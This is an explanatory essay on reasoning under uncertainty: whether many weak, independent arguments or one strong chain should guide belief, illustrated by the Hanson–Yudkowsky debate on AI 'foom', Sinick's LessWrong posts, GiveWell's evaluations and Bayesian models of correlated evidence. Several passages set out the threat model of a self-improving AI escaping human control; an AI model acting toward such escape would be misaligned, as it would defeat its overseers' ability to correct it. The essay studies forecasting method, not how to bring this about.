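# Many weak arguments versus one strong argument in reasoning about AI risk

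## What is the disagreement about, and where did it come from?

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about whether AI could improve itself so fast that humans lose control of it. They disagree partly about the technology but also, to a surprising extent, about how to reason about something nobody has yet seen happen. Some favor following the best available argument to its conclusion, while others favor collecting many rough considerations and seeing which conclusion most of them support.

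Someone with one detailed argument will answer by walking through it. An AI that is good at AI research can build a better AI. That AI builds a better one still, and each round takes less time than the last. Within months, or perhaps days, the system is so far ahead of its makers that they can no longer correct it. If each step holds up, this person accepts the conclusion, however odd it sounds.

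Someone with ten rough considerations may find no mistake in any of those steps and still doubt the conclusion. New technologies have mostly taken years to spread, rival companies copy one another's advances, and forecasts of sudden upheaval have a poor record. But some of the people who know the field best are frightened, and nobody has a proven way to control a machine much cleverer than its makers. None of these points settles much, and some of them conflict, so this person judges by the overall balance and treats the detailed argument as one consideration among several.

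The disagreement was already several years old when Jonah Sinick (in 2013) and Holden Karnofsky (in 2014) wrote the two main defences of relying on many weak arguments.

### The 2008 debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson were the main writers of *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about the systematic mistakes people make and how to correct them. Yudkowsky worked on AI theory at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit. Hanson was, and still is, an economist at George Mason University. In November and December 2008, they argued over dozens of posts on the blog about whether AI would "foom". This was Yudkowsky's word for a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for society to adjust.

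Yudkowsky reasoned from a causal model. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce human brains, which then produced science and industry in a tiny fraction of that time. But people never used that science to redesign the brain itself. An AI able to rewrite its own code would use each gain in its ability to make the next one. He expected an intelligence explosion to follow, and he thought it could happen inside a single project while the rest of the world carried on as usual.

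Hanson started from the history of economic growth, which he divided into a handful of eras, each with its own pace. By his rough estimates, the human economy doubled every quarter of a million years under foraging, every thousand years or so under farming, and about every fifteen years under industry. Another jump of that size would give an economy that doubles in weeks, and he thought the most likely cause would be machines able to replace human workers. His colleague Tyler Cowen, in *Discover Your Inner Economist* (2007), describes Hanson's belief in a "robot economy" that grows by more than 300 percent a year, which means doubling at least every six months, while wages may fall below subsistence. Cowen was not ready to accept this, though he thought any social thinker should have to face it. Although Hanson expected dramatic change, he rejected the idea that one team's machine would outgrow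 everybody else. He read the record as showing that growth came from many small innovations, which spread across the whole economy through leaks and trade.

Hanson and Yudkowsky could not settle this by looking at the evidence, because they disagreed about what counted as evidence. Hanson held that people are too fond of detailed stories about the future, that errors accumulate quickly in such stories, and that a forecaster should stick to concepts that have already worked well on a lot of past data. A more careful account of self-improving code would therefore not have persuaded him. Yudkowsky answered that foragers, farmers and factory owners all had the same kind of brain, so one could learn little from a trend across their eras about a process that changes the thinking machinery itself, however many growth statistics were added. Some readers complained that the two had talked past each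 other.

Both objections have some force, because Hanson was extrapolating from only two or three transitions and Yudkowsky had no earlier case to draw on.

### Inside views and outside views

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had already named the two kinds of forecast. An inside view comes from a model of the particular case, which covers what has to happen, in what order, and what might go wrong. An outside view leaves out most of those details and is based on how similar cases turned out, or on what the experts think.

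The standard evidence for outside views comes from studies of everyday tasks. The psychologist Roger Buehler and colleagues asked one group of people to make specific plans for their Christmas shopping and another simply to give a date when they would finish. The first group expected on average to finish more than a week before the holiday, and the second expected to finish four days before. Both finished about three days before. Students who expected to hand in an essay ten days early handed it in one day early. When the researchers asked when they usually finished such work, they also said one day early, so they could have forecast correctly from past experience but did not use it.

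This is good evidence about shopping and essays, where the new case closely resembles many old ones. It carries over less well to AI, since a forecaster must first choose what AI resembles. If AI is like steam power or electricity, the outside view suggests decades of gradual change. If it is like the arrival of humans among the other apes, the outside view is alarming. History doesn't establish which comparison is right, and people tend to choose one using whatever causal model they already have in mind.

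Whether someone takes an inside or outside view is also a separate question from whether they rely on one argument or many. Hanson's growth series is an outside view, but it is a single argument, and a person could rely on it far too much. Someone who weighs many considerations can include a causal model, which is an inside view, among them.

### Long chains and alternative routes

A conjunctive argument holds only if every step holds. Its probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps holding. Five steps at 80% each give about 33%.

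In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky took his example of a chain of reasoning from Hanson. It concerned cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Hanson listed ten propositions that together supported signing up and gave each a probability between 50% and 80%. Ten steps at 50% multiply to about 0.1%, and ten at 80% to about 11%, so the answer varies about a hundredfold within Hanson's own range. Karnofsky worried about still larger errors, which would arise if just one of the ten deserved a probability of one in 100,000 or if Hanson had overlooked some unlikely condition. Hanson distrusted Yudkowsky's chain of reasoning but used one himself for cryonics, so the same person can use both styles.

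In a disjunctive argument, by contrast, any one of several routes is enough. If there are three independent routes to a disaster, each with a 20% chance, the chance of at least one happening is 49%. AI risk can be framed either way, so the estimate depends a good deal on who lists the possibilities. A critic can list the things that must all happen for a fast takeoff to end in catastrophe, then multiply their probabilities. Someone worried about AI can instead list different ways people might lose control of it, such as a sudden intelligence explosion, a slow handover of decisions, or deliberate misuse by some group, and combine their probabilities to get the chance of at least one.

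Disjunctive arguments are easy to confuse with many weak arguments. A disjunctive argument lists different ways an event could happen, whereas Sinick's weak arguments are separate reasons to believe one claim and may all concern the same event happening in the same way.

### Bayes' rule

Probability theory has a standard way to add up reasons for belief. It is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 20% is one chance for and four against, or odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule in odds form is then

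new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a woman gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance. She then learns that an AI system has designed its own successor in half the usual time. She thinks there was a 60% chance of seeing this by now if a fast takeoff is coming and a 20% chance if it is not. The ratio of these chances is 3, so her odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4 and her probability rises to 43%. Chances of 6% and 2% would have given the same result, since only the ratio matters. Next she hears that the successor is barely better than the original. Given the first piece of news, she considers this half as probable if a fast takeoff is coming as if it is not, so her odds drop to 3:8 and her probability drops to 27%.

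An argument can also enter this calculation, though less easily. This requires estimating how much more often people would come up with an argument this persuasive for a true claim than for a false one. Clever people often produce persuasive arguments for false claims, especially about matters they cannot test, so the ratio may be closer to 1 than the argument's polish suggests. Yudkowsky's admirers might put the ratio for his causal model at 50, while Hanson's admirers might put it at 2. Both groups can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reach very different conclusions.

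### The cable and the hammock

Philosophers disagreed about this long before anyone worried about AI. In 1868 the American philosopher Charles Peirce criticized René Descartes for making philosophy depend on a single thread of inference. Peirce wanted philosophers to copy the successful sciences, which trust the number and variety of their arguments more than the conclusiveness of any one. In a sentence that opens the philosopher Susan Haack's *From the Chain to the Cable*, he wrote that philosophical reasoning should form "a cable whose fibers may be ever so slender", so long as they are numerous and closely connected, rather than a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link.

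Peirce wanted his fibres "intimately connected", whereas people who defend many weak arguments today usually want the arguments to be independent, so that one mistake cannot spoil them all. These demands sound opposed but may be compatible, since arguments can bear on the same conclusion while resting on separate facts. We can't tell from the cable metaphor whether a particular set of arguments does this.

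Hanson drew a similar contrast between himself and Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason. In *What Evidence Intuition?*, Hanson complained that philosophers rely too much on their own strong intuitions, and that Caplan does so when he defends morality and dualism, the view that the mind is more than the physical brain. Hanson thought an intuition counted as evidence, but that people should find out how widely others share it. He cited a survey about a company chairman who approves a plan purely for profit, not caring how it affects the environment. When the plan harmed the environment, 82% of people considered the harm intentional, but when it helped, 77% considered the help unintentional, even though the chairman's attitude was the same in both stories. A philosopher who considered only one of the stories could have based a large argument on that one intuition without noticing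 that people judge the other story differently.

Hanson's *Ignorance About Intuitions* compares Caplan's beliefs to "a long metal chain linked at only one end to a solid foundation". In this picture, reasoning mostly introduces errors as the chain gets longer, so it is wisest to stay close to the few intuitions that feel most certain. Hanson compares his own beliefs to a large hammock of string tied to hundreds of leaves on invisible trees, an image he adapts from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who had compared knowledge to a fabric. No single leaf deserves much trust, but the hammock stays up because each string joins many others and its owner keeps mending the ones that break.

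Caplan would probably have accepted the description. In a November 2009 post on Econlib, during an argument with Hanson over cryonics, he called it a truism that he feels pain and loves his children, "more certain than I could ever be about mere physics". He offered a bet in which Hanson would assign him science to read, and Caplan would pay for Hanson's time if the reading lowered his confidence. He also argued that Hanson's own research implied Hanson should take seriously how many people found his position ridiculous, and become less sure of himself.

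Caplan's support is awkward for anyone who trusts long arguments, though. He would take the metal chain as a reason to keep arguments short, so he could reject Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff as firmly as Hanson did.

### How the question reached GiveWell

GiveWell, which Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, asked donors for money by arguing that its work might help prevent a catastrophe. Once donors began asking Karnofsky about the institute, the dispute over method became a practical one, because somebody had to decide how much money to give on the basis of a speculative argument.

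He first answered briefly in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a post named after the conference he was about to attend. He wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides that deserved serious discussion, but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. A commenter, Paul Crowley, asked how even the best ordinary charity could compete with one that slightly lowers the risk of human extinction, for anyone who cares about total welfare.

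Karnofsky agreed with the point as stated but saw "an enormous gulf" between it and the claim that such charities were the best ones to support. It bothered him that the arguments sounded equally good whatever the facts about the world, the project or its staff. He explained that he would happily pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the numbers. He resisted paying when he had no real sense of the probability and the case for paying rested only on the size of the stakes. He called that a "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger talks someone out of his wallet by promising an absurdly large reward.

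Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later worked at GiveWell, replied that a person can be unable to name a probability and still be sure that it is above some floor. He did not know how the copper market would fare in thirty years, but he gave it at least a one in a thousand chance of doing really well. If the risk of extinction also has a floor, and donors can lower the risk even slightly, the comparison with a mugging fails. Karnofsky answered that he couldn't comfortably set any floor under the Institute's chance of success. Beckstead's argument seems strong when applied to the risk itself, but it is weaker when applied to one organisation's ability to reduce that risk, which is what Karnofsky had to judge.

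In 2011 GiveWell started GiveWell Labs to look into causes with less of a track record than bednets and vaccines. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and took its present name, Coefficient Giving, in November 2025. Over those years it became one of the largest funders of work on AI risk, so Karnofsky's views on how to weigh arguments came to matter a good deal to the people making them.

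Sinick, a mathematician by training, had been a research analyst at GiveWell and credited Karnofsky with helping him see the value of many weak arguments. When Karnofsky set out his own distinction in 2014, he claimed no originality for it and listed Sinick's idea among those that GiveWell readers would see as overlapping with it.

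## What was the 2013 case for many weak arguments?

Jonah Sinick came to the question through AI risk. He wanted to know whether donors should fund work on reducing it and, being a mathematician, he looked for one relatively strong argument that would settle the matter. Such an argument required a view on questions like what kind of AI people will build by default. He spent a long time thinking about and discussing that question, but his opinion kept changing, often by a lot, as he learned more. The same happened with other important questions that lacked clear-cut evidence, and although he hoped his views would stabilize over time, they didn't.

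Changing one's mind is not a fault, but changing it this often suggests overconfidence. If someone's 90% probabilities are accurate, at most one in nine of them should later fall to 10%.

Meanwhile, new information seemed to support the existing beliefs of some people Sinick knew more often than it supported his. This puzzled him because they weren't looking for a strong argument, and some of their reasons struck him as too weak to mention. He eventually decided that they were relying on many weak, largely independent arguments and taking whatever position those arguments collectively favored. Such agreement between separate lines of evidence is called consilience. He made his case for this approach in *Many Weak Arguments vs. One Relatively Strong Argument* (2013), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The post doesn't tally anyone's predictions, so the claim that these people were right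 more often is only his impression.

### Six reasons to study engineering

Sinick's main example has nothing to do with AI. He claimed that people who are undecided about what to study will, on average, earn more if they choose a quantitative subject. He gave six arguments for this and then attacked each one to show that it was weak.

| Argument | Counterargument |
|---|---|
| The degrees that go with the highest earnings are mostly in engineering, computer science, finance, economics, accounting and mathematics. | The people who choose them may have more ability or better-connected families. |
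| Outside medicine, law and management, the best-known high-paying jobs are in finance and software, which need quantitative skills. | School mathematics may be enough for those jobs, and strict grading could keep a student out of medical or law school. |
| Quantitative subjects attract intelligent students, so the degree signals intelligence to employers. | People can signal intelligence in other ways, and low grades send the opposite signal. |
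| Performance is easier to measure objectively in these subjects, so students get more practice at testing their beliefs, which makes them more capable in general. | Earnings may depend more on social connections, and a heavy workload leaves less time to make any. |
| Conventional wisdom holds that these degrees pay, and strong arguments to the contrary would probably have changed it. | Conventional wisdom is often wrong, and here it probably comes from the correlation in the first row. |
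| Clever people enjoy attacking conventional wisdom, yet Sinick had never heard his clever friends attack this piece of it. | They can't attack everything, and they may share some motive for believing it. |

Sinick wrote that eight years earlier he would have thought it hopeless to decide from a list like this. By 2013 he thought a person could be about 90% confident in the claim, which is enough to act on.

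His reason was that the counterarguments are mostly unrelated, so a critic needs many separate things to go right. Suppose each counterargument independently has a 50% chance of overpowering its argument. The chance that all six succeed is then (1/2)^6, or 1 in 64, which he gave as about 1.5%. He settled on 90% confidence rather than 98.5% because the counterarguments overlap. The worry about low grades, for example, appears twice. He chose the size of this reduction by judgement.

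### What the arithmetic leaves out

The 1 in 64 is the chance that every argument fails, so the remaining 98% or so is the chance that at least one holds, not the chance that the claim is true. For example, the third argument would hold if employers treat a mathematics degree as a sign of intelligence, but the claim could still be false if lower grades reduce the average student's earnings by more than that signal raises them.

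The same calculation works for the opposite claim. Someone could list six weak arguments that quantitative degrees reduce earnings, give each a 50% chance of surviving, and get a 98% chance that at least one survives, but the two claims can't both be 98% probable.

So Sinick needs another premise. He chose these arguments for their weakness, so he can't reasonably assume that any one that survives is enough to establish the claim. He could more reasonably assume that a set of arguments like this one is much easier to find if the claim is true than if it is false. That comparison is a likelihood ratio, which one of his readers, Vaniver, suggested using. Vaniver put the ratio for the first argument at perhaps 2, or 1.5 after allowing for the greater ability of the students. If all six arguments had a ratio of 1.5 and were independent, their combined ratio would be 1.5^6, or about 11. Someone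 who started at even odds would end at 92%, which is close to Sinick's figure. With a ratio of 1.2 for each argument, the same person would reach only 75%.

Sinick disliked this method. He thought nobody could estimate such ratios precisely, and that invented numbers make reasoning worse because people become anchored to them. But in a follow-up post he defended something very like the missing premise. He had started out thinking the claim somewhat more likely than not, then looked for arguments about it. He argued that if the claim were false, he would have found more and better arguments against it. He had also invited readers to supply counterarguments, and they offered none he hadn't already listed.

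He also recommended asking what the world would look like if the claim were true, writing down four to eight independent predictions, and checking them. This is better than collecting arguments, because a prediction can fail. But a successful prediction supports the claim only to the extent that it would have been less likely if the claim were false, and the procedure doesn't include checking that. For example, engineers would out-earn historians if engineering degrees raised earnings, but they might also do so if the degrees had no effect and the most employable students happened to like engineering.

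Sinick may also have had fewer than six separate arguments. His friends' silence is evidence only because they would normally attack conventional wisdom, and by his own account the conventional wisdom probably comes from the earnings correlation. If those three arguments are really one, he has four. If each of the four multiplies the odds by 1.5, someone who starts at even odds ends up at 84%.

### Euler and the Basel problem

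Sinick's model of justified confidence without proof came from eighteenth-century mathematics, and he described it in *The use of many independent lines of evidence* (2013). The problem was to find the exact value of

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

Pietro Mengoli raised the Basel problem in 1650, according to *Dances between continuous and discrete* (2019), and Gottfried Leibniz and the brothers Jakob and Johann Bernoulli later tried to solve it. Leonhard Euler solved it in 1735 by a method he could not justify.

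Isaac Newton had already shown that the sine function can be written as an endless polynomial. Divided by x, it is

sin x / x = 1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − …

An ordinary polynomial whose roots are all real can also be written as a product, with one factor for each root. The sine function is zero at every whole multiple of π, so Euler guessed that

sin x / x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²) …

Multiplying out the product gives an x² coefficient of −(1/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …). In the polynomial, the x² coefficient is −1/6. If the two expressions describe the same function, these coefficients must be equal, so the sum is π²/6.

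The guess was risky because rules that hold for finite products often fail for infinite ones, and because a function's zeros don't generally determine the function. For instance, e^x sin x has the same zeros as sin x but is a different function. Mathematicians had no general theorem covering such products until well into the nineteenth century.

But Euler had other reasons to trust his answer. In 1731 he had calculated the sum to six decimal places as 1.644934, and π²/6 gives the same digits. That agreement could have been an accident, but his method also gave values for the sums of reciprocal fourth, sixth and all higher even powers, and these also agreed with direct calculation. Putting x = π/2 into the product gave a formula for π that John Wallis had published in 1655. A similar product for 1 − sin x gave Leibniz's series, 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … = π/4. Euler called this "a great confirmation"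 of a method that some might think unreliable.

Sinick thought that all this might have justified a confidence above 99.9999%. He had never heard of a mathematical statement with such robust support turning out to be false, and he originally mentioned the roughly 25,000 mathematics papers posted online in 2012. A commenter calculated that even if every one of those papers had argued as Euler did, and Sinick would certainly have heard of any failure, hearing of none would suggest a reliability of only about 99.997%. Sinick removed the paper count but kept the 99.9999% figure, which he called a best guess based partly on tacit knowledge from graduate school.

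Other readers looked for counterexamples. George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that, up to any given number, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors. This holds for hundreds of millions of cases and first fails at 906,150,257. But checking another hundred million cases only repeats the same test, whereas Euler had a theory of why his formula should hold and tested it in several different ways. One reader offered a harder case, Augustin-Louis Cauchy's 1821 proof of the false claim that a sequence of continuous functions always has a continuous limit. Many known examples had seemed to support the claim. Sinick replied that Cauchy could have found a counterexample by considering x, x², x³ and so on between 0 and 1, where the limit is 0 everywhere except at 1, where it is 1. His critic thought this was obvious only in hindsight. Sinick's reply has some force, but it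 also means that Cauchy's evidence looked broad to Cauchy, and people arguing about AI are in no better position to see which examples they have missed.

Euler's case is a good example of independent evidence but not of weak evidence. A six-digit match is extremely unlikely if the formula is wrong, so that one check was stronger evidence than a long list of remarks about degrees and earnings. Another commenter observed that Euler's argument had only a few parts, all fairly strong, and that it would convince nobody without the idea of the product. Sinick didn't really disagree, though he thought Euler's reasoning was closer to many weak arguments than most mathematics is. Although Euler was already confident in the result, he published a second proof, which *New Proofs of the Basel Problem using Stochastic Processes* (2021) describes alongside the original. *Eulers Horizonte* (2025) lists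 a further paper from 1743 in which he derived the same sums from what he called an entirely different source.

### Why single arguments break

To show the alternative, Sinick tried to write one relatively strong argument about earnings. It went roughly as follows. Many well-paid jobs need some unknown amount of quantitative skill. A degree may lift a student over that threshold, but employers may not notice. That may not matter if the student can work his way up. Students who are already above the threshold may still need the degree to prove it. But the courses are hard and leave less time for anything else.

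He found this less useful than the list. It left out conventional wisdom and his friends' silence, which didn't fit into a story about thresholds. It also merged the separate arguments, so anyone who met a new objection would have to rethink the whole case. He thought this explained why his views on AI had been so unstable. When a conclusion rests entirely on one chain of reasoning, changing one input can reverse it.

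Sinick admitted that none of this would matter if the strong argument were strong enough. In his experience it rarely was, at least outside mathematics and the hard sciences, because the model behind it was usually wrong somewhere. He had seen this at GiveWell. At the end of 2009, its "conservative" estimate for its top charity was $545 per life saved. By the end of 2011, after it had reassessed that charity and come to prefer another, its best figure was $1,600. Sinick then found a problem in the new estimate, and the figure rose to $2,300. The work could do less good than expected in many small ways, and each time he had noticed one, he had thought it unlikely to matter and forgotten about it. He also thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting supported the same conclusion.

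Sinick thought that four to eight weak arguments would often outweigh one relatively strong argument. He thought most people could keep that many in their heads, and might weigh even more by gut feeling. He offered no test of these numbers, so the range is best read as a rule of thumb.

His next post, *Many Weak Arguments and the Typical Mind*, applied the idea to outside views. Yudkowsky had complained that everyone who takes an outside view picks a different set of comparable cases, gets a different answer, and in effect says, "I'm taking my reference class and going home." Sinick proposed using many outside views at once. For AI, that would mean considering steam power, electricity, the arrival of humans and the growth record together, without first deciding which is the right comparison. This makes a forecast less dependent on one arbitrary choice, but somebody still has to choose what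 goes on the list, and a list of eight inventions and one species will make a gradual takeoff look likely before any evidence about AI itself is considered.

Sinick also recommended paying more attention to a sensible person's belief than to a bad reason they give for it, because that reason may be one of a dozen, most of them unspoken. He thought most capable people reasoned from many weak arguments. His evidence was mainly the people he knew, his year at GiveWell, and a report about successful venture capitalists that he had not yet looked into.

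### Yudkowsky and the Penrose example

Sinick ended his original post with the example of the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that human consciousness involves something no computer can compute. Sinick thought this very unlikely and had several fairly strong arguments against it. In the past he would have simply concluded that Penrose was wrong, but he had come to think that "great physicists are often right" also deserved some weight. For example, Penrose might have expressed a sound idea badly.

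Yudkowsky objected that Penrose is wrong, and that it is worrying when someone introduces a new way of reasoning with an example where it produced more sympathy for a false conclusion. He added that anyone could come up with many weak arguments against Penrose, which Sinick had apparently not bothered to do once he had strong ones. He also thought the argument from authority was weaker than it looked. Even if computers can be conscious, it would not be very surprising for at least one famous physicist to have written a widely panned book denying it, so the book's existence is poor evidence that the physicist is right.

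Sinick replied that he was only recommending a hedge, just as people wear seat belts without expecting to crash. In one exchange he accepted a probability of around half a percent, give or take a factor of ten, and said his mistake had been to treat such chances as zero. Vaniver also objected that a great physicist's hunch is worth something while it is only a hunch, but his reputation adds very little once he has published his argument and others have checked it and found that it fails. Sinick still saw a small chance that Penrose had been unable to put his real argument into words.

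Yudkowsky was right that the example doesn't support the method, and Sinick added a note to the post saying so. The weak arguments taken together also point against Penrose. Sinick had changed his attitude because of a separate rule, that an argument with a small chance of being right should keep a small weight even after it seems to have failed. That rule is sensible, and Yudkowsky's objection doesn't refute it, but it mostly matters when the stakes are high enough for half a percent to change what somebody does.

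### Unnamed's objections

The most thorough criticism came from a commenter with the username Unnamed, who argued that weak arguments are easy to invent. People who want to believe something can produce as many as they like, but wanting a claim to be true doesn't help them make a rigorous case for it. They can also ignore weak opposing arguments more comfortably than a strong one.

Sinick answered that he had meant people to list and compare the arguments on both sides, not to pick a position and then collect support for it. If the question is important, he said, they should also ask their opponents for arguments. This helps, but a biased person still decides how much weight to give each argument, so each one added to the list is another chance to skew the result.

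Unnamed next pointed out that counting arguments can mislead even an honest person. Someone who lives among Blues will hear many weak arguments for Blue positions and few for Green ones, so counting them will keep him Blue whatever the truth is. He would do better to compare the best Blue argument he knows with the best Green one. The arguments may also share a hidden source. A dozen studies might take different approaches to a question but all come from the same four researchers, or a newcomer to nutrition might read one book against carbohydrates and come away with twenty arguments that all depend on its author's judgement. Sinick conceded that these were "serious weaknesses".

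They are especially serious for AI risk. The people who worry about it have read many of the same books and know one another, and the same is true of many who dismiss it. Someone in either group could list many reasons in an afternoon without finding much independent evidence.

Unnamed also complained that a list hides how an argument fits together. Evidence against one step of a conjunctive argument counts directly against the conclusion, but on a list it looks like one more small point on the other side. Sinick granted this too, but said it is often unclear how far an argument is conjunctive or disjunctive, and pointed to Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute for an example. That uncertainty weakens the advantage of a structured argument, but it doesn't make a list better, because whoever writes the list has to know the structure to decide how much each point should count.

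Finally, Unnamed suspected that a few arguments usually provide most of the support for a conclusion, so the rest could be left out. If so, a person who has found the best two or three gains little from the next five. Sinick replied that five more are easy enough to keep track of, which is true but doesn't show that they are worth having.

### Strong evidence, and what Sinick conceded

Another commenter, Kawoomba, questioned the contrast between many weak arguments and one strong one. Kawoomba argued that people should follow one strong piece of evidence even if it is the only piece, since one reliable experiment can overturn an established theory. A knowledgeable person should rarely find strong evidence for something false, but can find weak evidence for almost anything. Kawoomba also argued that Sinick's "single relatively strong argument" about earnings was only his weak arguments combined.

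Sinick revised the post in response. He explained that he used to follow the strongest argument and ignore the weaker ones on the other side, and that he now sometimes let enough weak arguments outweigh it. Kawoomba found that uncontroversial. Sinick said he had known it in the abstract for years without applying it.

By this point Kawoomba and Sinick disagreed mainly about how often strong evidence is available. When it is available, Kawoomba's advice follows from Bayes' rule, since one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 outweighs eight independent pieces with ratios of 2, which combine to 256. Sinick replied that arguments about human affairs often seem to have a ratio of 1,000 when the true ratio is closer to 3. His experience with GiveWell's estimates gives this some support, but probability theory can't establish it because it is a claim about people's judgement.

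Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, similarly thought that LessWrong readers probably relied too much on single arguments more often than they made the opposite mistake, because the site attracted people trained in mathematics and philosophy. Sinick, who was impressed by GiveWell, had noticed his own overreliance on single arguments. But Muehlhauser didn't think that probability theory favored either approach, and he wanted stronger evidence before he would call many weak arguments reliably better.

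Sinick accepted most of this. He suspected that when careful people go wrong with many weak arguments, it is usually because the arguments share a hidden cause, as when an investor finds four good reasons to buy into a bubble. He said that both methods fail badly, in different situations, and that he had not switched to many weak arguments for everything. In his follow-up he wrote that using the two together gives better results than using many weak arguments alone. He already thought that many weak arguments usually beat a single strong one, so he preferred the combination to either method alone. Using many arguments keeps any one model from deciding everything, and scrutinizing each argument closely shows how it might fail. Arguments that would fail for different reasons are probably independent and worth adding up, but if they would all fail for the same reason, they amount to one argument.

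Two years later, in *Rationality is about pattern recognition, not reasoning* (2015), he called his own "many weak arguments" picture flawed. He now thought that good judgement came mainly from trained perception, much as people recognize a cat without being able to explain how, and that people mostly added explicit arguments of either kind afterwards. This makes the method harder to assess, because other people can't check trained perception the way they can check a list of arguments.

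The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo tried to reopen the debate in *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments* (2023). He had already concluded that one strong argument beats many weak ones. His experience also matched a suggestion he had come across, that listeners judge a case by the average quality of its arguments rather than their sum. When people asked why he expected advanced AI soon, he would give his reasons in order of importance. He often felt that he would have been more convincing if he had stopped after two, because someone would challenge a doubtful reason further down the list and, if he couldn't defend it, reject the rest as well. Another participant suspected that people simply respond to whatever they have most to say about.

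Kokotajlo's experience concerns what persuades people rather than what they ought to believe. But he thought averaging can be a reasonable shortcut, because one bad argument is some evidence that the speaker has poor judgement and that his better arguments may have flaws the listener can't see.

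## When do weak arguments add up to strong evidence?

Kokotajlo's listeners seemed to average his arguments. Under Bayes' rule, a person should instead multiply the arguments' likelihood ratios, provided the arguments are independent. Starting from even odds, six independent arguments with a ratio of 2 each give odds of 2⁶, or 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. One argument with a ratio of 64 gives the same result, so probability theory alone is no reason to prefer either style.

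Statisticians often take logarithms of likelihood ratios so that they can add instead of multiplying. In base 2, a ratio of 2 counts as one unit, a ratio of 64 as six, and an opposing argument with a ratio of 1/2 as minus one. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, asks whether one item of evidence worth ten units deserves more consideration than ten independent items worth one each. Both total ten units, so any reason to prefer one must come from doubts about the numbers.

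The combined odds depend heavily on how accurately each likelihood ratio is estimated. Someone who takes each of six ratios to be 2 when it is really 1.5 will get odds of 64 to 1 instead of 11 to 1. Errors in both directions partly cancel, which is an advantage of having many arguments, but errors compound if the person consistently overestimates how strong the arguments are.

Independence here means that, for someone who already knew whether the claim was true, finding argument A would not change the chance of finding argument B. In symbols, P(A and B | claim) = P(A | claim) × P(B | claim), and the same must hold if the claim is false. Two good arguments for a true claim will often turn up together just because the claim is true, which is compatible with this kind of independence.

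### What correlation does

Suppose each argument is like a reading from a cheap thermometer. The readings center on one value if the claim is true and on another if it is false. Their errors follow a bell curve, and any two errors have the same correlation, r. Averaging n independent readings divides the variance of the error by n. With correlated readings, the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be with independent ones, and the evidence shrinks by that factor:

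total log likelihood ratio = sum of the separate log likelihood ratios ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

In the table, the starting odds are even and every argument has a likelihood ratio of 2. With six arguments and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3.5. This reduces six units of evidence to about 1.7, which lowers the final odds from 64:1 to about 3.3:1.

| Correlation | Six arguments | Unlimited arguments |
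|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 to 1 (98.5%) | no limit |
| 0.1 | 16 to 1 (94%) | 1,024 to 1 (99.9%) |
| 0.2 | 8 to 1 (89%) | 32 to 1 (97%) |
| 0.5 | 3.3 to 1 (77%) | 4 to 1 (80%) |
| 1 (all repeat one source) | 2 to 1 (67%) | 2 to 1 (67%) |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between arguments, which few people would notice in a list of them, cuts the odds by three quarters. At 0.5, no number of arguments can provide stronger evidence than two independent ones.

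The formula comes from research on expert advice. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that n dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones, which is n/(1 + (n − 1)r) if every pair has the same correlation r. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, found that one more correlated expert usually adds very little, a result they called surprising.

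Experts' judgments can be highly correlated. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60, which by the formula makes the thirteen worth about 1.6 independent forecasters. This probably understates their value, since people who are all roughly right will agree for that reason alone, and only correlation between their errors makes their combined forecast less reliable. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling.

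So a new adviser who thinks differently can be more useful than one with a slightly better record who thinks like everybody else. But disagreement isn't valuable in itself. In Broomell and Budescu's model, careless judges are also less correlated with one another, because random errors mask what they have in common.

In *Combining Forecasts*, the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong suggests making forecasts more independent by using different data or different methods. Someone forecasting American imports of Japanese cars could make one forecast from American import figures and another from Japan's own reports. Arguments about a fast takeoff use different data if one relies on the history of economic growth and another on measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, but five essays about self-improving code probably don't.

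Asking several AI systems for their opinions raises the same difficulty. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested heavily discounted exact repeats of an earlier message. But three agents that share a model family, document collection or tool may still provide much less information than their three separate messages appear to. People, too, can easily spot a verbatim copy, but are more likely to count the same source twice when the wording changes.

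### The investor and the bubble

Sinick illustrates a hidden shared cause with an investor considering a startup. The sector is growing, the investor's colleagues like it, the project looks good on its merits, and impressive people are moving into the field. A bubble could produce all four of these seemingly separate reasons to invest, including the investor's favorable opinion of the project.

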